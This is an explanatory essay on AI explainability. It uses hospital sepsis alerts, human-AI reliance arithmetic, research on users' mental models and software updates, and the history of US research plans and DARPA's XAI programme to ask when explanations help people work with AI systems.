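# Explainability of AI systems as a research priority, and why it matters where people and machines work together

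## What does it mean to explain an AI system to the people who work with it?

Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain an AI system's outputs and actions to the people they concern. The field that studies it is often called explainable AI, or XAI. It grew out of the medical advice programs of the 1970s and revived in the 2010s, as neural networks took over tasks that hand-written rules had done badly. Governments have named it a research priority since 2016, often arguing that people cannot work well with a machine they do not understand. That claim combines two questions, whether an explanation accurately describes what the system did and whether it helps the person who receives it, and an explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other.

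Hospital sepsis alerts are a useful example because many different people have to deal with them. Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that kills about 11 million people a year, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Some hospitals therefore use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates one such system, COMPOSER, in two San Diego emergency departments. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 13 doctors and 7 nurses who used another, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS).

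The alert that TREWS replaced was easy to explain because it followed a written rule. It fired when a patient met at least two standard criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for a failing organ. COMPOSER is a neural network that takes in laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and medications, and returns a score for the risk of sepsis within the next four hours. Nobody wrote a rule for that score or decided, for example, how much a falling blood pressure should count in an elderly patient with kidney disease. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusted a large set of numbers, the network's weights, until the scores fitted what had happened to past patients. The engineers can print out every weight, but even they cannot tell from the printout why one patient scored high, because the score comes from all the weights acting together and a single weight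 need not correspond to any medical idea.

### The terms, and how official documents use them

An explanation tells a particular person why an AI system produced a given output or took a given action. This definition builds on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question.

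Explainability is one aspect of transparency. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the US Food and Drug Administration issued with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2024, uses "transparency" to cover whatever a device's audiences ought to know, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, the "logic" by which it reached a result. Explainability is the degree to which someone can put that logic in terms a person understands. A company could be quite transparent about a sepsis model, publishing its error rates and describing the hospitals that supplied its data, and still be unable to explain any of its alerts.

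Mechanistic interpretability is the narrower study of how a network's internal computations cause its behaviour. For example, a researcher might alter one internal signal and check whether the risk score changes.

Official documents use "interpretability" in different senses. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, a White House document, it means that users can make sense of a system's behaviour in context. The council distinguishes this from explainability, which it treats as a technical problem. *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide from DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses "interpretability" for the whole science of making AI understandable, from a model's internal mechanisms to the behaviour of systems whose internals nobody can inspect. Many researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability"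 interchangeably. The difference matters to anyone reading a funding call, because money for "interpretability" could pay for a study of how nurses read a screen or a study of the arithmetic inside a network.

### What people ask for when they ask why

Miller's central finding is that when people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened rather than something else, which Miller calls the foil. The foil determines what counts as an answer, because a cause that fits both the fact and the foil equally well doesn't explain why one happened and not the other. For example, a nurse who asks why an alert came up for the man in bed 4 may want to know why it flagged sepsis rather than dehydration, why it flagged him rather than the woman in bed 5, who has the same fever, or why it came up now rather than on arrival. Miller takes this three-way distinction from the philosophers Van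 Bouwel and Weber. "His pulse is racing" may well answer the question about timing, but it doesn't answer the one about dehydration, which also makes the pulse race.

Contrasts also make the explainer's job easier, because only the difference between two cases matters. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", the program need only mention the six legs, not the eyes, wings or stings. But people tend to leave the foil unsaid. A colleague would guess it from tone and circumstance, while a system has to use a default, and the obvious one ("why an alert rather than no alert?") requires listing every cause. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions have no foil because people are simply curious about how a fact came about, and those questions need a longer explanation.

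People also select one or two causes from a long list as *the* explanation, and their biases influence which ones they choose. They prefer causes to statistics, so a generalisation about what usually happens doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with an underlying cause. Miller sums this up as "probabilities probably don't matter", but that needs qualifying on a hospital ward. Earlier testing had found that only about one COMPOSER alert in five was correct at the sensitivity the San Diego hospitals chose. That figure doesn't explain anything about the man in bed 4, but a nurse needs to know it to judge how much weight to give any alert.

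The figure describes the whole system, and the racing pulse accounts for a single output. Both are explanations in ordinary speech, but they serve different purposes. Knowledge of the whole system contributes to what psychologists call a mental model, a person's understanding of what a system can do, how it does it and when it fails. The clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed had built their mental models of TREWS mostly by watching it across many patients and by asking colleagues. These models were often wrong in detail. Some clinicians thought that TREWS checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the old alert had, but it had learned patterns from five years of records. The TREWS page starred the measurements that mattered most for each patient, but clinicians under pressure had little time to explore them. This fits the view in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies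 expert committee's report on research needs, that in fast-moving work explanations mainly improve the mental model a person brings to the next case, while the current decision depends on what the display shows in real time.

Finally, Miller argues that explanation is social, a transfer of knowledge fitted to what the other person already believes. In an invented dialogue, a user asks the insect-sorting program why a picture is a spider and not a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it got eight, it highlights the legs on the image. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The user then asks why the animal couldn't be an octopus, and the program answers that it only sorts arthropods. The questions move from the picture to the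 counting method, the training data and the program's purpose, and no single explanation written in advance would have covered them all.

By that standard, a list of factors on a screen is only raw material for an explanation. Miller calls it causal attribution, and argues that most of the field had stopped there. In the subtitle of *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller and colleagues warn of "inmates running the asylum", meaning engineers who build explanations that satisfy engineers. The older medical programs had the same weakness. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, could show the chain of rules behind a conclusion. The National Academies credit such traces with improving trust and insight, but note that explanations in this tradition tend to be monologues that run longer than the listener wants and sometimes use unfamiliar terms.

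Most of this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. The argument for applying it to machines is that users attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the kinds of answers a person would give. That seems likely enough, but it does not show that a contrastive explanation from a sepsis model would improve anyone's decisions.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

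Suppose the alert for bed 4 lists fever, a fast pulse and rising lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Suppose the score actually rose because a doctor had started an antibiotic an hour earlier, and past patients on that drug had often turned out to have sepsis. Any clinician would find the list convincing, but it would be a false explanation of the score. It would also hide what the doctor most needs to know, that the score reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

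In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged the field to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the model's output, while a plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge assumes produced the prediction.

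Someone who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation, so Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness. They also rule out users' success, using an invented case in which a program highlights words to explain its verdicts on a text. It highlights random content words when the verdict is right and random punctuation when the verdict is wrong. Users trust the verdicts with the nicer-looking highlights and perform better as a result, although the highlighted words played no part in the verdict. An explanation can therefore help users without being faithful to the model. It can also be faithful without being useful, as a printout of COMPOSER's weights would be on the ward.

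Researchers disagree about whether designers should aim for plausibility at all. Miller allows that when the goal is trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) rejects this view, arguing that the person asking wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, and that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. The second view seems safer for a sepsis alert, because about four in five alerts are false, and a persuasive list of reasons would be as persuasive for false alerts as for true ones.

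Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since every explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. The degree is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and rely on indirect measures, whose results can vary with the task and the model. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still classes faithfulness as an open validation problem. The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is widest when the explanation is in fluent prose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this makes their explanations of themselves plausible by default.

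### Five people, one alert

Nurses, doctors, engineers, patients and regulators all have reason to ask about a sepsis alert. They differ in how much time they have and in the alternatives they compare the alert with. Some want to know about one patient's alert, while others want to know how the software works in general. An explanation full enough for an engineer would contain more detail than a nurse could use.

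The nurse has the least time. When a nurse in San Diego opened the chart of a patient at risk, COMPOSER showed an advisory with its "top reasons" and three possible replies: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already under way, or will notify the doctor immediately. The nurse has to decide whether to interrupt a doctor for this patient or carry on with the others. Two or three findings that the nurse can check at the bedside would be enough, if the nurse already has some idea of how often the alert is wrong. It also helps to know when the model's prediction is unreliable, and COMPOSER marks cases unlike its training data as "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm. Boussina and colleagues counted about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses answered more than half of them by saying they would notify a doctor.

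Doctors who receive sepsis alerts from software are still responsible for the diagnosis. They need to weigh sepsis against the alternatives and to know what the software could not take into account. One doctor told Henry and colleagues that it "can't help you with what it can't see." Another wanted to know which patients the developers had validated it on, and whether those patients resembled the ones in the doctor's own department. These clinicians had little interest in the calculation behind an individual alert and did not think it would change their decisions.

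That finding goes against a common assumption, but it comes from a single hospital, from people who had used the system for at least six months, and from a team that included TREWS's developers. More important, this version of TREWS sent alerts only after a sign of organ trouble, so doctors could check the alerts themselves. They suggested that clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert that later proved right, would make them act before any symptom showed. However, *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review, lists algorithms' lack of transparency among the reasons some other professionals gave for distrusting such systems.

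The engineer is mainly concerned with how the system performs across all patients, and rarely with the one in bed 4. In San Diego the technical team tracked the median of every input on a dashboard to catch faulty data or a change in the patients arriving. Every two weeks they also checked how many cases the model caught and how many of its alerts were correct. An engineer who finds a fault then has to locate its cause, and is the only one of the five who could make much use of an account of the network's internal computations.

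A patient, by contrast, is likely to ask, "Why are you giving me this drug?" The risk score is at most part of the answer, because a doctor made the decision. Patients may also want to know whether the software works for people like them. The FDA principles include patients among the audiences for transparency and suggest plain language where it aids understanding. However, COMPOSER's advisory was built for nurses, and the ethics board waived informed consent for the study.

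The regulator has to decide whether anyone should use the software, and on what evidence. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance on a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. An adequate explanation can therefore help keep a product outside the agency's review. However, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency's position is that professionals may not be able to make such a review when the software is for time-critical decisions. The research-training company CITI Program lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that remain devices. TREWS went through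 review and received clearance in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

A regulator can use evidence about outcomes. After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% Boussina and colleagues would have expected without it. The study compared periods before and after the launch, without randomisation, and only one of the two hospitals showed a significant fall in deaths. It also cannot show whether the explanation contributed to the improvement, because the "top reasons" came as part of the alert and no comparison group of nurses received the alert without them.

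## Why might explanation matter more when people and machines work together?

The argument that joint work raises the need for explanation starts from a choice people face repeatedly when they share a task with an AI system. They must decide, case by case, whether to accept its output, correct it or take over the work, as when a nurse acts on a sepsis alert or sets it aside. Accepting every output gives the same result as leaving the machine alone, and there is no point in having the machine if the person rejects everything it produces. To do better, the person has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. An explanation could supply that knowledge, for example by showing that an alert depends on a blood pressure reading from a loose cuff. When a machine works alone, nobody has to make this choice, so nobody needs the knowledge at that moment.

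The last step in the argument, from needing to know when a machine fails to needing an explanation of what it did, is doubtful, because people can learn a system's weaknesses from experience or published error rates without hearing any reasons. The National Academies committee connects the two needs through situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. In its account, explanations give a person a better mental model, which improves situation awareness in later cases. The committee expects the need for explanations and real-time displays to grow, because systems that learn can change faster than their users' understanding of them. This is the committee's opinion, and the experiments it cites address only parts of the argument.

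### Accepting and rejecting advice

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on telling good advice from bad. Take a question with two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *s* the share of its right advice that the person accepts, and *d* the share of its wrong advice that the person rejects. The team is right when the AI is right and the person accepts, or when the AI is wrong and the person rejects, so the team's accuracy is

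T = a·s + (1 − a)·d

| User | a | s | d | T | d/(1 − s) | Ratio needed to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Trusting | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| Well informed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 12 | 4 |
| Well informed, with a better AI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 12 | 19 |

The suspicious user rejects correct advice (under-reliance), and the trusting user accepts wrong advice (over-reliance). Both get slightly worse results than the AI alone, which scores 0.80. Only the well-informed user comes close to appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

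The last two columns come from asking when T exceeds *a*. The errors that the person catches, (1 − a)·d, have to outnumber the right answers that the person spoils, a·(1 − s). Rearranged, the condition is

d/(1 − s) > a/(1 − a)

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to reject wrong advice than right advice. Someone who accepts and rejects at random has a ratio of 1. Someone who ignores the advice, and is equally accurate whether the machine is right or wrong, beats the machine only by being more accurate overall. A person who is less accurate than the machine overall can therefore improve on it only by being unusually good at the cases it gets wrong, or by knowing which cases those are. Explanation might supply that knowledge, which is the best reason to think it could matter to a team.

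The condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. The ratio has to exceed 4 when the AI is right 80% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time, so a person who raises the weaker system's accuracy by eight points lowers the stronger one's by nearly two. To help the stronger system while still catching 60% of its errors, that person could reject only about 3% of its right answers. The possible gain also shrinks, from 20 points to 5, and the person has fewer chances to learn how the AI fails, because they see one error in twenty cases instead of one in five. Whether the remaining errors are worth the effort of catching depends on how much harm they do. The formula counts every error equally, but a hospital might well accept some unnecessary blood tests, and a lower T, to miss fewer cases of sepsis.

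Mercado and colleagues (2016), in an experiment the National Academies cite, measured both *s* and *d* as they gave people increasing amounts of information about a software agent that advised them. Adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding its uncertainty then increased correct acceptance by only 2% but correct rejection by 14%, about as much as the reasoning had. The National Academies committee also cites studies in which explanations raised trust without giving people meaningful new information. Such explanations tend to raise *s* and lower *d*, which can easily leave the team worse off.

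### Learning where a machine fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people learn a machine's weak spots. Online workers inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. A worker who always accepted advice from an AI with 80% accuracy would therefore break even. Because the game set the right answers at random, workers could not learn to inspect the objects themselves, and the only way to make money was to learn when to trust Marvin.

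Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern. It might fail on every small circle, for example, and nothing else. Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They assigned 25 workers to each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so the scores probably overstate how well the average user would do.

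Most workers gradually found the boundary. One lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, then lost more money on small blue circles before working out that colour was irrelevant. Complicated boundaries were harder to learn. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two separate groups of objects, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one, and they generally earned less when they could see more features of each object. Irregular errors hurt workers' choices more. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects inside the problem group and 15% of those outside it, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half. People can therefore work much better with one system than with another that is equally accurate.

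These experiments support the claim that a person needs to know when a machine fails. They do not test whether explanations provide that knowledge, because the workers learned from immediate feedback on every decision. A nurse might wait days to find out whether an alert was right, or never find out. Bansal and colleagues caution that an account of how a system works may not show when it will fail, and that reading one can take as long as doing the task. They suggest explaining the error boundary itself. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) develops a similar idea, in which developers tell users how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. That would be an explanation of the system as a whole, which developers could produce without looking inside the model.

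Evidence on mental models is still rather limited. Research on human teams suggests that people who share an understanding of the task and of each other can predict what their teammates will need. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) found few studies that had tried to measure a comparable understanding between people and AI. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) described little prior research comparing patterns of AI error. Trials that give users explanations are more common, and they test the effect of explanations more directly.

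### When an update breaks the mental model

An update to an AI system can invalidate the mental model a user has spent months building. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an AI with 95% accuracy to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version with 98% accuracy whose errors occur on elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, the doctor may now make worse decisions about those patients.

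The group tested this possibility in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and in a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers played 150 rounds of the Marvin game, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, which introduced no new kinds of error. If the old Marvin had failed on blue squares, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had handled correctly. Team scores rose after the compatible update, but after the incompatible one they fell below those of teams that had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to relearn the boundary.

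Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. The researchers trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, for predicting reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital. The larger training set always gave a more accurate model, but that model failed on between 24% and 60% of the cases that its predecessor had got right. Their remedy was a new training objective:

L<sub>c</sub> = L + λ·D

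Here L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much the extra penalty counts. Up to a point, the extra penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Beyond that point, developers had to choose between compatibility and accuracy.

A developer could instead explain what had changed. The National Academies recommend research on quick ways to convey how and when a system's behaviour has changed, because suppliers can update software remotely with little notice to users. Bansal and colleagues see explanation as a complement to compatible updates but doubt that it would be enough on its own. Updates may come too often for busy experts to keep retraining, a single update can change a great many decisions, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in terms people understand. Collaboration therefore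 creates a need to know about change, but developers can reduce that need by changing less of what users have learned to rely on.

### The pathology example

The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) predicted that most AI systems would collaborate with people rather than replace them. It also described a much-cited result that seems to show how much a team can gain. In a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, the winning AI had an error rate of 7.5% and a pathologist had one of 3.5%, but together they reached 0.5%. This would be complementary performance, where a team does better than either partner alone, and *Beyond Accuracy* cites the same work as an example of this in human-AI teams.

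In the original study, however, the competition's organisers had one pathologist examine the 130 test slides independently. Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, then combined the pathologist's judgements with their system's predictions, by a method the paper does not describe. The pathologist never saw the AI's output, so had no advice to accept or reject. The result shows that the two made their mistakes on different slides, as a successful team needs to, but it cannot show that a pathologist working with the system would have known when to trust it.

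Each "error rate" is 1 minus the area under the curve (AUC) that Wang and colleagues report, so it is also not a share of wrong diagnoses. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. The AUC was 0.995 for the merged result, 0.966 for the pathologist alone and 0.925 for the AI alone.

The combination's advantage did not last long. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists later results on the same test slides, including an AUC of 0.994 for a Harvard and MIT system working alone. A combination with that newer system might have scored higher, but a person could have added almost nothing on this measure.

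### Does collaboration really raise the need?

Explanation also matters when systems work autonomously. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, investigators will want to know why it did not brake, and they cannot ask a driver. An auditor checking thousands of automatic loan refusals has a similar problem. The 2016 plan itself placed its call for explainable and transparent systems mainly under safety, not under collaboration. But people working with a machine need explanations more often and more quickly. An investigator may have months to examine one crash, while a nurse has perhaps a minute for each alert. The distinction between autonomous and collaborative work is less clear when an AI agent works alone for hours and then hands its results to a person.

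A good track record may also be enough when a system is stable and people get frequent feedback. Most passengers board aeroplanes without knowing why they fly, and the workers in the Marvin game learned when to trust the system from its record alone. But a single overall figure is not much help with individual decisions, because someone who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time can't tell which 20% of its answers are wrong. The record has to show which kinds of case go wrong, and it has to remain true. New patients or a software update can make it misleading, and rare errors may take years to form a visible pattern. The case for explanation is therefore stronger where feedback is slow or conditions change.

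The most serious difficulty arises when AI far outperforms the people who are supposed to check it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared doctors with MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that coordinates several AI agents, on simulated cases. MAI-DxO started from a patient's first complaint and chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. It was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, it was right on 80%, against 47% for the doctors. Most of the advantage came from the underlying language models. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 79% on the hard cases by itself, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed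 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

With a gap that wide, a doctor's corrections could easily do harm. Diagnosis offers many possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong one still has to find the right one. If *c* is the chance of doing so, the condition for improving on the AI becomes

d/(1 − s) > a/((1 − a)·c)

If doctors who reject the system's diagnosis then find the right one 36% of the time, as they did when working alone, they would have to be about 14 times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. The 36% may be too high, since the cases the system gets wrong may also be harder for people.

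But the study did not measure what happens when doctors and the system work together. It also compared the system with generalists working individually, although specialists or medical teams usually handle such difficult cases. The study's use of simulation is probably a smaller weakness than it would once have been. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a separate study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. That study's tests included actual emergency cases. Microsoft plans a hospital test with Beth Israel in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

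Even if doctors should rarely overrule such a system, they may still need explanations from it. A doctor who remains responsible for a treatment has to justify it to the patient, and "the software chose it" is hardly a justification. This is a reason to provide explanations, but it doesn't show that they would make any diagnosis more accurate. Changed conditions are a better reason to expect human intervention to help. A system that is right on 83% of published cases may do worse in a hospital with different patients or equipment, and the people there may notice first. To do so, they mainly need a sound mental model of the system's limits, and an explanation of any one diagnosis adds only a little to that.

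People also know things that the machine does not. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record may not show. A patient may also prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, and an accurate diagnosis does not settle that choice. An explanation could reveal that a recommendation wrongly assumes the patient takes the medicine or wants to live as long as possible. But the person could also tell the machine directly. The National Academies call for research on how people can explain their goals and intentions to AI, which they describe as understudied.

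Finally, doctors might learn from a system that diagnoses better than they do. A plausible explanation of why a rash and a low platelet count suggest lupus can teach them sound medicine even if the system reached its diagnosis some other way. But to learn when to trust the system, they need a faithful explanation of how it reached that diagnosis.

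## How has the United States ranked explainability among its research priorities?

Successive US administrations have included explainability under various headings in their research plans and budget memos, usually with a reason for wanting it, but the government has never published a numbered ranking of AI research topics that includes it. Between 2016 and 2026, the main reason shifted from users' trust to ethics and then to national security. The preferred word also changed from "explainability" to "interpretability", and in July 2026 the White House dropped both words from its annual list of research priorities.

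### The 2016 plan and the "third wave"

The National Science and Technology Council released the first US national plan for AI research in October 2016 to steer federal money towards work that industry was unlikely to do. The second of its seven strategies covered human-AI collaboration, the third ethics, and the fourth safety and security, though the council noted that the numbering did not indicate importance. The plan dealt with explainability mainly under safety, where it called for explainable and transparent systems that users would trust and find acceptable, and that would reliably do what the user intended.

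The council's main example came from medicine, where a doctor needs reasons to justify a diagnosis or a treatment. Deep learning systems rarely provide these reasons, but some older methods do. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that anyone can follow. The council considered such methods generally less accurate, and it wanted researchers to build systems that could explain their own results. Explanations alone could not achieve everything on the council's list, because a system with convincing explanations may earn a doctor's trust and still do something the doctor never intended.

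The council also saw explanation as part of a possible third wave of AI. In the first wave, which peaked in the 1980s, programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as if-then rules. In the second, from the 2000s, systems learned from data. In the third, which the council thought might be starting, engineers would give learned models "an explanation and correction interface" so that people could see the basis for an output and how reliable it was. These systems would also build explanatory models of the world for their own use, which might let them learn quickly and handle unfamiliar tasks.

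General ability has advanced further than explanation, although on this view the two would arrive together. Today's language models handle a far wider range of tasks than anything available in 2016, largely because their developers trained bigger networks on more data. Those developers still often cannot tell why a model gave a particular answer.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA had started on the problem before the council's plan came out. It conceived its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015, invited proposals in August 2016 and funded research from May 2017 until 2021. David Gunning, who managed the programme, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory set out its aims in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (2019). The intended users were people who depend on an AI system's output and are accountable for what they do with it, such as an intelligence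 analyst who needs to know why a system has picked out certain activity for investigation, or the operator of an autonomous vehicle who needs to know how it makes decisions before sending it on its next mission. DARPA wanted these users to understand the system, trust it when it deserved trust and manage it effectively.

Eleven teams from universities and companies built explainable systems, using three broad approaches. In "deep explanation", researchers changed how a neural network learned so that its internal signals would correspond to things people recognise. Others used models whose structure people could follow from the start. In "model induction", researchers studied a model without looking inside it, by varying its inputs and watching its outputs, and then built a simpler model that imitated it. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the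 psychology of explanation and how to measure whether an explanation worked. The Naval Research Laboratory helped with evaluation.

DARPA also required the teams to test their systems on people. This was a change for a field in which, as Miller complained, engineers mostly built explanations to satisfy other engineers. In the basic design, some participants did a task with the AI's explanations and others used the same AI without them. Researchers could add a group that received partial explanations, or one that used a standard system that couldn't explain itself. They measured users' satisfaction, their mental models, their performance on the task and whether they trusted the system appropriately. They needed all of these measures because a person can like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the system's behaviour or make better decisions.

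One of the programme's experiments showed that these measures can diverge. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) used human demonstrations to teach a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a plan of actions, such as grasping, pushing and twisting, with a model of the forces involved. People who watched a live display of the robot's internal decisions trusted it more than people who read a short written summary. But the parts of the system that were best at increasing trust were not necessarily those that contributed most to opening the bottle. An engineer who designed the display only to increase trust could therefore leave out much of what made the robot succeed.

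After the programme ended, its managers and evaluator assessed it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). About 12,700 people had taken part in the user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance when the task was hard enough for people to need them, but the effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effects of explanations could change over time. The managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suited every user.

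The result about wrong answers matters most for collaboration, but it comes from only a few teams. These teams studied different tasks, so their results are hard to combine. The managers were also judging a programme they had run.

DARPA began with much the same assumption as the council, that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. But by 2021 the managers thought that training a system to explain itself could sometimes make it more accurate, because the explanations gave it extra guidance about what to learn. They acknowledged that researchers still had to work out when it would.

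### Ethics and teamwork in the updated plans

The first Trump administration updated the national plan in 2019, while the XAI teams were still at work. Lewis-Burke Associates' *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D*, a summary by a government relations firm, links the update to an executive order on AI from that February. The administration kept the original seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry. Miliard, in *Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity*, told health care readers that the White House wanted "explainable" systems rather than black boxes. The updated plan still covered explainability under safety and addressed it more explicitly under ethics. The council had already made the ethical argument in the 2016 plan, where it asked for decisions that people could interpret and so examine for bias.

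By the Biden administration's update of May 2023, ethics had become a central reason to study explainability. In its summary of the plan, the National Science and Technology Council listed explainability among the aims of research on ethics, along with privacy, fairness and accountability. More than 60 people and organisations had commented on what the update should cover, and most raised ethics or safety. The council also pointed researchers to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document that includes "notice and explanation" among five protections everyone should have. XAI had been concerned with people who use AI systems at work, but this protection would also cover people affected by a system they never use, such as an applicant whose bank uses AI to refuse a loan.

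The council pointed out that even if the technical problem were solved, somebody would still have to communicate the explanation. Research in psychology and communication has found that people generally overestimate how well others understand them, so an engineer may be sure that a nurse will follow an explanation that the nurse finds baffling. The council therefore called for fundamental research on communication, which would require very different expertise from the study of neural networks.

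In its chapter on human-AI teams, the council also described opacity as a possible barrier to the trust that a team needs. It described other barriers that explaining a single output would do less to remove. People expect a machine to respond the same way to the same input, but some AI systems include deliberate randomness and others keep changing as they learn. People also have to allow for outputs that may be wrong. The council therefore wanted research on "appropriately calibrated trust", which may mean either more or less trust.

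Many organisations keep a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what an AI system does. In the same chapter, the council warned that, according to early research, this does not always catch errors or lead to sound decisions, and can make a system look more robust or fairer than it is. This weakens the argument that showing people a machine's reasons is enough to let them correct it. The council asked for controlled experiments with the people who would use such systems. It also recognised, as the XAI teams had found, that designers who try to give users enough information can easily give them too much.

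The council made two other requests in the 2023 update that anticipated later programmes. It wanted AI systems to have "recorders", so that investigators could work out what had gone wrong between the person and the machine after a failure. It also wanted techniques for explaining the outputs of large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. This second request takes up a single sentence in the chapter on long-term research.

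### National security and the return to Washington's budget memos

In April 2025, the second Trump administration invited comments on a plan to replace the 2023 one. The new plan would cover the following three to five years and aim to preserve American dominance in AI. *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, contains 332 responses. In late June 2026, NITRD's list of federal AI research documents still did not include a new plan, so the 2023 plan appears to be the most recent.

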